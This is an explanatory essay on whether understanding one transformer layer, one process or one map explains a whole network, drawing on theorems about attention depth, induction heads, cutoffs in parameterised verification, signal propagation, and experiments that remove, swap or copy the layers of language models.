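$Z_A$ is the total weight on Alice's tokens before the softmax divides by the overall total, and $N_A$ is the weighted sum of their values. $N_B$ and $Z_B$ are the same quantities for Bob's markers and the final "?". Alice can compute $N_A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing Bob's markers, because the query comes from the final "?", which both of them know, and in the first layer a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. For each head, she sends Bob her average $N_A/Z_A$, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of $Z_A$. Her full message is a constant times $h\,m\,p$ bits long. Bob combines it with $N_B$ and $Z_B$, runs the rest of the transformer and reads off his bit. The message must be at least $k$ bits long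 for this to work, and $k = (n-1)/2$, so $h\,m\,p$ must be at least proportional to $n$.

The argument holds whatever the network does to each token separately, before or after the attention step, so a larger MLP wouldn't help. The limitation is that a single layer can compare tokens with one another only once. With two layers, the first can record at each of Alice's bits which marker precedes it. Alice then can't compute her part alone, so the proof no longer applies.

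With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough for any $n$, and the precision needs to grow only as $\log n$. Doubling the length of the text doubles the minimum size for one layer, but two layers need only a constant number of extra bits per number, so the gap between them is exponential.

The gap concerns growth, and the theorem rules out less at the size of real models than it seems to. For one layer of GPT-2 small, at 16 bits per number, $h\,m\,p$ is about 147,000, while the model reads at most 1,024 tokens. So the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer of this size solving the task over the model's whole context. One-layer models don't form induction heads in practice, probably as much because of how they are trained as because of limits on what one layer can compute.

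### More depth, more tasks

Similar gaps exist for other tasks. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied the task of finding the smallest value of a simple function over all pairs of tokens. With two layers, each token can first find its best partner, and the network can then choose the best pair. One layer compares each token with the sequence only once, so the MLP must do most of the computation. Two layers with one head each can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of parameters proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For one layer, the number grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{k}$, where $k$ increases with the length of the sequence. If that layer has one head of the same dimension as in the two-layer solution, $k$ is already 9 for 82 tokens.

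Another such task is applying one function to the result of another, such as finding someone's mother and then her birthplace. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, showed that a layer with $H$ heads of dimension $d$ and $p$-bit precision cannot do this reliably over $n$ entries if $H(d+1)p < n\log n$. Their proof also uses messages between people who each hold part of the input.

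Each further layer lets a transformer solve some task at a much smaller size, so understanding a pair of layers would not reveal everything new that depth can bring. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved this in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. For any fixed number of layers $L$, there is a task, a chain of $L$ lookups, that $L+1$ layers can solve at a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$, while $L$ layers need a size that grows as a power of $n$.

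Here too, the theorem matters in principle. It rules out an $L$-layer model if $H\,d\,p$ is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a million tokens the bound is about 1.06, and $H\,d\,p$ is larger than that in every real model. Chen and colleagues also show that the number of layers isn't the only thing that matters. One small layer can follow the chain if the model writes out each intermediate result as text and reads it back in. If tokens can read from later tokens as well as earlier ones, which GPT models don't allow, about $\log L$ layers are enough.

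Induction itself doesn't require more than two layers, even when the pattern is longer. A first-order induction head matches only the current token to an earlier occurrence, but a head of order $k$ matches all of the last $k$ tokens. Previous constructions needed three layers, or a number of heads that grew with $k$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for every $k$.

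The first head in this construction averages the $k$ tokens before each position, and the weight triples with each step back. For $k=3$ the weights are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. Different sequences of three tokens give different averages, so a single vector records both the tokens and their order. The second head compares this vector with a similar one for the last $k$ tokens, including the current one. The MLP between the two heads computes that second vector by dropping the oldest token and adding the newest. The oldest token has more weight than the others combined, so the MLP can pick it out with a simple threshold and subtract it. The second head then attends wherever the two vectors point in the same direction.

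The length of the vectors doesn't depend on $k$, but the weights become harder to tell apart as $k$ grows, and the construction needs about $\log T + k$ bits per number for a text of $T$ tokens. The construction also shows only that suitable weights exist. The paper proves a result about learning only for the first-order case, in a simplified model where most components are already set correctly.

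### What the theorem does not show

All these results depend on what counts as one layer, so whether a behaviour arises "between units" depends partly on where the designers drew the boundary. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) changes the attention step so that each key also carries information about the preceding token. In ordinary transformers, a simple readout of the stream after one attention layer identified the next token in the paper's induction task 0.86 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing (0.78 per cent). When the modification was strong enough, the next token could be read after one layer in models of every depth the paper tested. The modified layer does by itself what normally takes a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in the next.

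More importantly, the theorem by Sanford and colleagues is about what one layer can compute, so it leaves open whether someone who understands both layers can explain the pair. A single gear can't keep time either, but someone who knows a clock's gears and how they mesh can explain how the clock does.

For induction heads, the explanation is short. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, build one by hand from two standard parts. One part retrieves the preceding token at every position, and the other looks up the most recent position preceded by a given token. In the sequence ACABDACDCA, the final A has occurred three times before, followed by C, B and C. The lookup finds the most recent of these following tokens, so the network predicts C. Each part works as it would in any other construction, and their combination explains the behaviour without any further principle.

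This fits Anderson's distinction rather well. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by taking a trained two-layer model apart, not by predicting them from what they knew about one-layer models. Others could then put the mechanism together from its pieces.

An account of single heads leaves out the connections between them. A head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and a later head can use the result only if it reads from those directions. The label "previous-token head" doesn't specify these directions, so we have to use the weights. Multiplying the earlier head's output matrix by the later head's key matrix shows how strongly the two are connected. Someone with a catalogue of all 144 heads in this 12-layer model would still have to check 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each for three possible types of composition.

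Even that would cover only the attention heads. We can't multiply matrices through an MLP, because it contains a nonlinear step. The two-layer construction for longer patterns depends on such a step, so knowing both of its heads and the directions they use would not be enough to explain the pair.

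## The view that one unit suffices only with a rule for combining copies

We can explain an induction head from its two parts because we know that the later head uses the earlier head's output as a key. The conditional view holds that every explanation from parts needs a rule like this for combining them. This broad claim is hard to deny, but it is useful only where someone can state the rule and confirm that a system follows it with less work than studying the whole system.

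### Nearly separate parts

The classic statement of this view is Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which uses mathematics that Simon and Ando had published the year before. Simon accepted, as Anderson later did, that the behaviour of a complex system is hard to infer from its parts and their laws. But some complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Over short periods, each group behaves almost independently of the others. Over longer periods, the groups affect one another, but only through aggregates such as an average.

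Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has one temperature. Once the cubicles in each room match, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

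A small version shows why. Room A has cubicles with temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, room B has cubicles with $T_3$ and $T_4$, and only the second and third cubicles share a wall between the rooms. Let $a$ be the rate at which heat passes through a partition and $b$ the much lower rate for the wall. Then the difference inside room A and the difference between the rooms' averages change as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(T_1-T_2) = -2a(T_1-T_2) + b(T_2-T_3), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(T_A-T_B) = -b(T_2-T_3).$$

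With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$ per hour, the temperature difference inside a room halves about every 21 minutes, and the difference between rooms halves about every 69 hours. After the first few hours, $T_2 - T_3$ is nearly the same as $T_A - T_B$, so the second equation involves only the two averages. The partition rate $a$ doesn't appear in it, so we can predict how the rooms exchange heat without knowing anything about their partitions.

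Simon thought that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have this property, although many in nature do. The economy has it only partly, because most prices depend mainly on a few other prices, but consumption has strong links to nearly every industry. A transformer's residual stream is similar to consumption in this respect, since every layer reads it and adds to it. The later head of an induction pair also needs more than an aggregate, because the average of the earlier head's records over all positions would not show which position followed an A.

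Simon also suggested that we may understand nearly decomposable systems and overlook the rest. If so, science's many successes in explaining systems by their parts are weak evidence of how often such explanations are possible.

### Two units that we understand completely

We can separate knowledge of the unit from knowledge of the combination by choosing units so simple that nothing about them is hidden. One is the *tent map*,

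$$T(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

where ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. $T$ doubles $x$ up to ½ and then descends in a straight line to 0, so its graph looks like a tent. The other unit is the *halving map*, $H(x) = x/2 + 1$.

Telgarsky used chains of tent maps in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) to compare deep and shallow networks. Each further copy folds the graph at half its height and stretches the result to twice the height. This doubles the number of straight pieces, so $k$ copies give $2^k$ pieces. Twenty copies, with 40 artificial neurons in total, produce 1,048,576 pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least $2^k - 1$ neurons to produce $2^k$ pieces, since each neuron can add only one bend.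 According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), Telgarsky later showed that shallow networks can't even approximate certain functions of this kind without exponentially many neurons.

But how much the chain gains from its depth depends on what we measure. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's size by the size of its weights instead of the number of its neurons. By that measure, a network that represents $k$ tent maps has a size of at least $(2^k-1)2^k$ at any depth, and depth brings little or no benefit.

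Knowing $T$ completely doesn't help much to predict the output for an input we know only approximately. Every piece of the graph has a slope of $2^k$ or $-2^k$, so a small error doubles with each copy. If we start at 0.3, the values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on. If we start at 0.300001, the values still agree to within about 0.001 after ten copies. After twenty, one chain is at 0.8 and the other is at about 0.15. An error of $10^{-6}$ grows to the size of the whole interval in about 20 copies, because $2^{20}$ is about a million.

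Other questions about the same chain are easy to answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that $T$ maps every number between 0 and 1 to a number in the same interval, so the output of one copy is a valid input for the next. The output therefore stays in that interval however many copies we chain together. If the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, so are the outputs, because each output value comes from two inputs and the stretching halves the density around each of them. We can therefore guarantee the range and predict the distribution after a thousand copies, but to predict a single output we would need to know the input to about 300 decimal places.

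The halving map does the opposite to errors. It leaves the number 2 unchanged, and it halves the distance of any other number from 2:

$$x_k - 2 = \frac{x_0 - 2}{2^k}.$$

If the chain starts at 10, the next values are 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and after 20 copies the value is within 0.00001 of 2. We can predict the output of a long chain without knowing its input. The number 2 is a *fixed point*, a state that a repeated step leaves unchanged, and some trained looped transformers also approach a fixed point. But a chain that always ends at the same number loses all information about its input, so a network that has to answer questions about its input can't shrink every difference between inputs this way.

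For both maps, the rule for combining copies is that each acts on the output of the previous one, so the slopes multiply. A slope of 2 makes the chain unpredictable in detail, while a slope of ½ makes it predictable, and we can find either slope from a single copy. Layers with different weights stretch errors by different factors, so we would have to know the factor for every layer.

### How errors in layer-by-layer explanations add up

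Suppose researchers have described each layer of a network almost correctly. Whether the descriptions together explain the network depends on what happens to their errors.

Recall that layer $i$ turns the state $h_i$ into $h_i + F_i(h_i)$. Let $G_i$ be the researchers' description of $F_i$, and $g_i$ the state that we get by using the descriptions in place of the layers. We need two numbers. One is $\varepsilon$, the largest error of any single description, so that $|F_i(x) - G_i(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for all $x$. The other is a *Lipschitz constant* $K$, which limits how strongly a layer reacts to changes: if its input changes by some distance, what it adds changes by at most $K$ times that distance. After one more layer, the error $e_i = |h_i - g_i|$ has three sources:

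$$e_{i+1} \le \underbrace{e_i}_{\text{earlier error}} + \underbrace{|F_i(h_i) - F_i(g_i)|}_{\text{layer's reaction to it}} + \underbrace{|F_i(g_i) - G_i(g_i)|}_{\text{new error}} \le (1+K)\,e_i + \varepsilon.$$

Both versions start from the same input, so $e_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $n$ times gives a geometric series:

$$e_n \le \varepsilon\left[1 + (1+K) + \dots + (1+K)^{n-1}\right] = \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+K)^n - 1}{K}.$$

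For 80 layers, the result depends heavily on $K$:

| $K$ | Growth factor $(1+K)^{80}$ | Largest possible total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 $\varepsilon$ |
| 0.01 | about 2.2 | about 122 $\varepsilon$ |
| 0.1 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 $\varepsilon$ |

If every description is accurate to within 0.001 units, the total error is at most 0.12 units in the second row and at most 20 in the third. We could therefore understand the layers of two networks equally well but understand one network as a whole much better than the other.

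This is a worst-case bound, and it can be far larger than the actual error, as the halving map shows. Written as a layer, $H$ adds $F(x) = 1 - x/2$ to its input, so $K$ is ½ and the bound grows by half with every copy. After 80 copies it is more than $10^{14}\,\varepsilon$. The actual error never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, because each copy halves the earlier error before adding its own. The bound is so much larger because it ignores the direction of $F$'s effect on the error, and the term $-x/2$ always reduces the earlier error. So although a small bound can show that an explanation holds up, a large one doesn't show that it fails.

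Errors in random directions also partly cancel. If the layers neither stretched nor shrank them, 80 independent errors of size $\varepsilon$ would typically add up to $\sqrt{80}\,\varepsilon$, or about $9\varepsilon$. We can't count on this when the layers have the same weights, because one description then covers all of them and any error in it recurs at every layer. Someone who described the halving map as $x/2 + 1.01$ would predict that the chain settles at 2.02 instead of 2, which doubles the original error of 0.01.

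$K$ can't be inferred from the size of a layer's step, so the angles that Liu and colleagues measured don't show how errors grow. A layer could add a long vector that is the same for every input, which would make $K$ zero, or a short one that changes sharply with the input. The Jacobians that Aubry and colleagues computed are more relevant, though they describe a layer's behavior only near the inputs tested.

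Measuring $\varepsilon$ also raises a practical problem, because researchers usually test a description on states that the real network produces, while a chain of descriptions soon produces slightly different ones. The derivation still works if we measure $\varepsilon$ only on real states, but then $K$ has to limit how strongly the descriptions react to changes. An explanation made of sharp if-then rules can fit every layer well on real data and still go wrong when we chain its parts together. The same problem affects replacement models, which substitute more readable parts for those of the original network.

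### Networks of identical processes

Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem in which the copies are identical *processes*, meaning small programs with a finite number of states. Many systems must work with any number of copies of one process, such as the protocols that keep the memories of several processors consistent. A program called a model checker can search all the joint states of a given number of copies for errors. But ten processes with ten states each already have up to ten billion joint states, and however many copies are checked, an error might first appear with one more. *Parameterised verification* is the search for a single proof that covers every number of copies.

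No algorithm can do this correctly for every process and every property, so the problem is *undecidable*. The thesis *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Systems* credits this result to a 1986 paper by Apt and Kozen. Proofs of such results typically make the processes simulate a simple computer. The number of processes in a certain state can serve as a counter, and a machine with two counters can run any program. Some network of these processes then reaches a particular state if and only if the program eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. So even if we know everything about a process, we may have no general way of finding out what its copies can do together.

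Restricting how the processes interact can make the problem solvable. For example, suppose processes in a ring pass a single token in one direction. Each process must eventually pass the token on, and it may use a shared printer only while it holds the token. We want to check that two processes never print at once and that every process that asks for the printer eventually gets it. Khalimov's *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives an example of this kind in which checking four processes is enough, because if the ring of four is correct, every larger ring is too. Four is then a *cutoff*, meaning that a property that holds for up to four copies also holds for any larger number.

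Emerson and Namjoshi first proved in 1995 that such rings have small cutoffs. As Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) explain in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, the idea is to follow in full detail the processes that a property refers to, and to record only how the token travels between them. For any two processes in the ring, the others lie in the two gaps between them and can affect the pair only by delaying the token. One process in a gap has the same effect as a thousand, as long as the property doesn't refer to an exact number of steps. The cutoff for properties of two processes is therefore four, the pair plus one process in each gap.

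The proof depends on how little information the token carries. Aminof and colleagues point out that the problem for one-way rings becomes undecidable again if the token carries a single bit. They proved that the problem is also undecidable for two-way rings if the processes can choose both where to send the token and which side to accept it from. We can't determine from a good account of one process whether the problem is decidable unless the account includes what the process can pass on and to whom.

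Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, studied processes that meet in pairs and change state together. They asked whether all the processes can reach a final state whenever there are enough of them. If $n$ processes can do this and so can $n+1$, then any number from $n^2$ upwards can too, because we can split them into groups of $n$ and $n+1$ that finish one after another. With $n = 3$, for example, ten processes split into groups of 3, 3 and 4.

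The argument fails if one process, a leader, runs a program of its own, because only one of the groups can contain it. Horn and Sangnier showed that with a leader, the time needed to decide whether a cutoff exists can exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) proved in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols Is Easy* that without a leader, the decision takes only polynomial time. The difficulty also depends on the property being checked. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that it is easy to determine whether some number of processes can put at least one of them in a given state, but extremely hard to determine whether they can put exactly one there.

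Even where a cutoff exists, it can be large. Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, constructed a system in which one process goes round a cycle of three states while the others go round a cycle of five. A particular state becomes reachable only when both cycles are at the right points at the same time, which first happens after 14 steps. Each step permanently removes one process. One more process is needed to start the cycles and another to enter the state, so the network must have at least 16, and testing every smaller network would not reveal that the state can be reached.

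If two cycles have $p$ and $q$ states, where $p$ and $q$ have no common factor, the number of copies needed is $pq + 1$, so the cutoff grows at least quadratically. In systems where one process can broadcast to all the others, the cutoff can grow faster than any tower of exponentials whose height is the size of the process. So small networks can be a poor guide to larger ones even when all the copies are identical, just as studying one-layer transformers did not reveal induction heads.

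Practical systems can be much easier to verify. Jaber and colleagues found conditions for a small cutoff, and a computer can check these conditions quickly from the definition of one process. They applied them to seven systems, including a landing protocol for small airports that NASA had proposed. The cutoffs were between 2 and 5, and verification took 0.12 to 17.1 seconds. Without a cutoff, the time grew roughly exponentially with the number of processes, and no system with more than nine processes could be checked within half an hour. These cases fit the conditional view well, because researchers could confirm the rule by examining one unit and then check only a few copies to settle the question for all sizes.

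The analogy with neural networks is limited. A trained network has a fixed number of layers, so undecidability rules out a general method but not an answer for one particular network. In principle, someone could settle any question about GPT-2's outputs by trying every text it accepts, but there are far too many to try. Cutoff theorems for identical processes also don't apply directly to ordinary transformers, whose layers have different weights. The theorems fit looped transformers better, because a user can change the number of passes without changing the weights.

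### Layers with random weights

In untrained networks with random weights, a calculation about one layer predicts what happens at every depth. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) developed this theory of *signal propagation* in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*.

Consider a plain network, without the addition that carries a layer's input past it. A neuron in the next layer receives

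$$u' = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\varphi(u_j) + b,$$

where $u_j$ is the input to neuron $j$ of the current layer and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function. The weights $w_j$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and $b$ is a random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. If the layer is very wide, the average over its neurons hardly depends on which weights were drawn. We can then follow a single number, the mean square $q$ of the neurons' inputs:

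$$q' = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(u)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $u$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $q$. This is similar to Simon's building, where each room affects the next only through its average.

If $\varphi$ is ReLU, it sets half of the inputs to zero on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)^2] = q/2$. With $\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_b^2 = 1$, the rule becomes $q' = q/2 + 1$, which is the halving map. The mean square settles at 2 for any input, and we know this without examining any layer beyond the first.

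A similar calculation shows what happens to two inputs that differ slightly. The mean square of a small difference changes in each layer by the factor

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi'(u)^2\right],$$

where $\varphi'$ is the slope of $\varphi$. If $\chi$ is below 1, small differences shrink with depth and the network treats similar inputs more and more alike. If it is above 1, they grow, as they do in a chain of tent maps. Poole and colleagues describe this as a transition from order to chaos. In the chaotic phase, the curvature of the function that the network computes grows exponentially with depth but not with width, and they proved that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently. The tent map is therefore no oddity, since random weights alone can produce the same kind of complexity.

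The theory also helps engineers decide how to start training. During training, the gradient travels backwards through the layers, and its mean square changes by the same factor $\chi$ in each. After 100 layers, about 0.003 per cent of the mean square remains if $\chi$ is 0.9, but it grows nearly 14,000-fold if $\chi$ is 1.1. Schoenholz and colleagues found that deep networks train well only at or near the boundary between the phases, where $\chi$ is 1. The review *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) adds that starting at the boundary speeds up learning substantially.

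However, the calculation requires the weights to be independent of one another and of the signals they multiply. Newly drawn random weights meet this requirement, but training adjusts all the layers together on the same data, so the weights of a later layer come to depend on the outputs of earlier layers. The terms in the sum for $u'$ are no longer independent, and the mean square is no longer enough to predict the next layer. *The Expressivity and Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that theories of this type had not covered the link between actual training and what a network can express. The match that Aubry and colleagues found between the layers of trained language models is a sign of such dependence.

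Induction heads are an example of what the theory leaves out. If the weights of GPT-2 small were random, on average only a twelfth of the squared length of one head's output would lie in the 64 dimensions from which another head computes its keys. Training can raise this share for particular pairs of heads, and an induction pair needs some such connection to work. A theory that averages over random weights can predict the size of the signals in both heads, but not that one head will use the other's output.

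## Do layers of the same design do the same job?

Averages over random weights don't describe trained layers, so researchers experiment on trained models. They remove a layer, move it or replace it with another, and measure how much the model's predictions change.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated Veit and colleagues' deletion experiment on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer hardly affected the predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbours, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original's prediction accuracy without retraining, so they usually still ranked the same token first. The first layer was again an exception, since a model without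 it spread its probability over a great many tokens and became useless. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one of them. In Dherin and Munn's expansion, a swap affects only the terms in which one layer's output depends on what another has added. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the two layers hardly depend on each other, but they could still do different jobs. For example, one could identify the language of a text while the other keeps track of open quotation marks.

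GPT-2 withstood these changes better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and because removing a GPT-2 layer removes fewer parameters.

### What removal tests miss

A layer that can be removed with little effect on a test score may still do a different job from its neighbours, one that the test does not measure.

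Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed long runs of layers at once. For each length, they cut out the run whose output was most similar to its input, then briefly retrained the model to compensate. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, barely fell until they had removed more than 40 per cent of its 80 layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35 per cent in Mistral-7B and 20 per cent in the Qwen models.

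Removing any number of layers made the same Llama model worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its loss on ordinary web text also rose steadily. So the layers that looked dispensable on MMLU were doing something that MMLU doesn't measure. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter little for storing knowledge but more for reasoning.

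The effect of removing layers also depends on how answers are scored. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU after removing layers. When the models had to write out an answer, instead of only assigning probabilities to the options, removing middle and deeper layers substantially reduced accuracy. Gromov and colleagues saw no such early decline when Llama-2-70B wrote out its reasoning on MMLU. However, with written reasoning, that model's accuracy was only about 43 per cent before any layers were removed, compared with 69 per cent without it, so it had less room to fall.

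Even if removing a layer had no detectable effect, that wouldn't show that two layers are alike, because later layers may make up for the loss, as backup heads do. Removing several layers together can therefore do more damage than the separate removals suggest. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 per cent respectively. Removing all three raised it by 22.3 per cent, more than the 18 per cent expected from compounding the separate increases.

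Which layers seem dispensable also depends on how researchers look for them. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the data and objective researchers use to choose layers, as well as on the model. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), the pattern of redundant layers in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially when researchers change the objective. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that model families also differ, with similar layers sitting close together in some and spread across the whole depth in others.

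### Why the states look alike

A layer that changes the state only slightly can still be essential, although a popular way of finding dispensable layers is to look for those that change it least. When Garcia removed the five layers of Llama-3.1-8B whose outputs most resembled their inputs, all of them early layers, perplexity rose to more than eight times its original value. It rose to about 2.4 times the original when five layers were removed at random, and to about 1.6 times with the best method in the comparison.

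States at different depths look alike partly because each layer adds to what is already there. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how much similarity this produces by itself. Their measure of similarity, $s_{ij}$, compares how the states after layers $i$ and $j$ arrange the same set of texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. From it they calculate roughly how many distinct states a model with $L$ layers goes through:

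$$D = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}}.$$

If all the states are identical, every $s_{ij}$ is 1 and $D$ is 1. If they are all unrelated, only the $L$ comparisons of a state with itself contribute, and $D$ is $L$.

Now suppose that the layers' additions are all equally large and completely unrelated. The state after layer 21 still contains everything in the state after layer 20, plus one more addition, and the similarity between them is 20/21, or 0.95. In general $s_{ij} = i/j$ when $i$ is the earlier layer. The sum over all pairs is then $L(L+1)/2$, so

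$$D = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is below 2 however deep the network is. A model with 32 layers that have nothing in common would score 1.94.

The larger models in the study, with 32 to 64 layers, scored between 1.15 and 2.30. The scores are low mostly because the layers' additions are summed. However, 15 of the 16 models also scored 20 to 44 per cent below the value for unrelated additions. Gahtan and colleagues trace this mainly to correlations between the layers' additions, so the layers have something in common. They warn against reading a low score as evidence that a model's layers go unused.

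### Copies of one layer

A more direct way to find out whether layers do the same job is to put one in the place of the others. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, did this in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and in BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. They left the outer layers as they were and altered a stretch in the middle, which they made longer and longer. From the least to the most harmful, the alterations were:

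| Alteration | What the middle layers do |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All run on the same input; the average of their outputs becomes the next input, three times over |
| Random order | Each runs once, in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | Each runs once, from last to first |
| Parallel | All run once on the same input, and the model averages their outputs |
| Skip | None of them runs |
| Middle repeat | All get the weights of the centre layer |

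Shuffling the layers did less damage than skipping them, so a middle layer can still contribute when its input comes from a different layer than usual. This suggests that the middle layers read and write the residual stream in compatible ways, while the first and last few layers differ from them. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, comparing the states at different depths showed the same pattern, with a separate first layer, a small group after it, a large and fairly uniform middle, and one or two separate layers at the end.

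But replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer was the most harmful alteration, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. If the middle layers did the same job, the copies should have worked about as well as the originals, but using them was worse than removing the layers. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated layer pushed the state away from the range in which the middle layers normally operate, and that the last two layers then behaved abnormally. So the middle layers can share a common format without being interchangeable.

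This is the most important result for anyone who hopes to study one layer and apply the findings to the rest. If they described the centre layer perfectly and assumed the other middle layers were the same, they would be describing the network with copies of the centre layer, which doesn't work.

The experiment doesn't rule out Liu and colleagues' proposal that the layers all do the same job with different errors. If each of 16 layers adds the same useful vector plus an independent error of size $e$, the errors partly cancel and come to about $4e$. If the 16 layers are instead copies of one layer, their errors can all point the same way and add up to $16e$. Copying would then fail even though the original layers all did the same job.

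Garcia tried a gentler replacement, copying one layer's weights into a single neighbouring layer. Garcia measured the damage by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs, even in the worse of the two copying directions. In Qwen3-8B, no pair was below 0.10.

To interpret these numbers, we need to compare them with the effect of removing a layer entirely. Removing layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B raises perplexity by 9.2 per cent, or the loss by 0.088. Replacing layer 11 with layer 12, or 12 with 11, raises the loss by at most 0.005. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layer 5 raises the loss by 0.050, while replacement between layers 4 and 5, the best pair, raises it by 0.036. The comparison is rough because Garcia used different texts for the two measurements, but it suggests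 that the two Llama layers do much the same job, whereas in GPT-2 Medium a copy of the neighbouring layer is only slightly better than no layer.

Swapping two layers never hurt performance more than replacing one with a copy of the other, which makes sense because a swap keeps both. In two Pythia models, the gap between the two effects grew during training. We would expect this if training gives layers of the same design increasingly different jobs while leaving their exact order less important.

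Layer order matters more for some tasks than for others. When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers of Llama2-7B in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where it fell steeply. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculation, multiplying the $16.50 price of a pair of shorts by three, but got $50.50 instead of $49.50.

### Four proposed stages

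Lad and colleagues propose that the layers of a language model fall into four stages with different jobs:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins tokens into words and names | The model fails without its first layer, and early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Works out what the tokens mean in context | Readouts find more and more information in the state, but the predicted next token hardly improves |
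| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and the prediction approaches its final form |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer useful and adjusts confidence | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

Researchers have found some of the parts that do these jobs. For instance, an early attention head in Pythia-2.8B moves information from the first pieces of a long word to its last piece. In GPT-2 XL, readouts that combined several neurons predicted whether the next token would be "ing" better than any single neuron did, which fits the idea that many components contribute to the prediction.

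Most of this evidence is indirect, though, and Lad and colleagues call it tentative. They say the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and several stages can overlap in one layer. Some signs also have other explanations. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that a head that pays less attention to the last five tokens may be attending further back, or to more tokens at once. And in some Pythia models, the final layers make the probability more spread out again instead of sharpening the prediction.

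In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that different depths do different jobs. They had Pythia-6.9B answer an MMLU question, for which the valid answers are A, B, C and D, and replaced its state at one layer with the state from another task, for which the valid answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with one of the four letters when they replaced the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it at a late layer. The early layers had evidently not yet determined which answers were allowed, so the remaining layers could still do so. By the later layers, the allowed answers were already determined, and the model was choosing among them.

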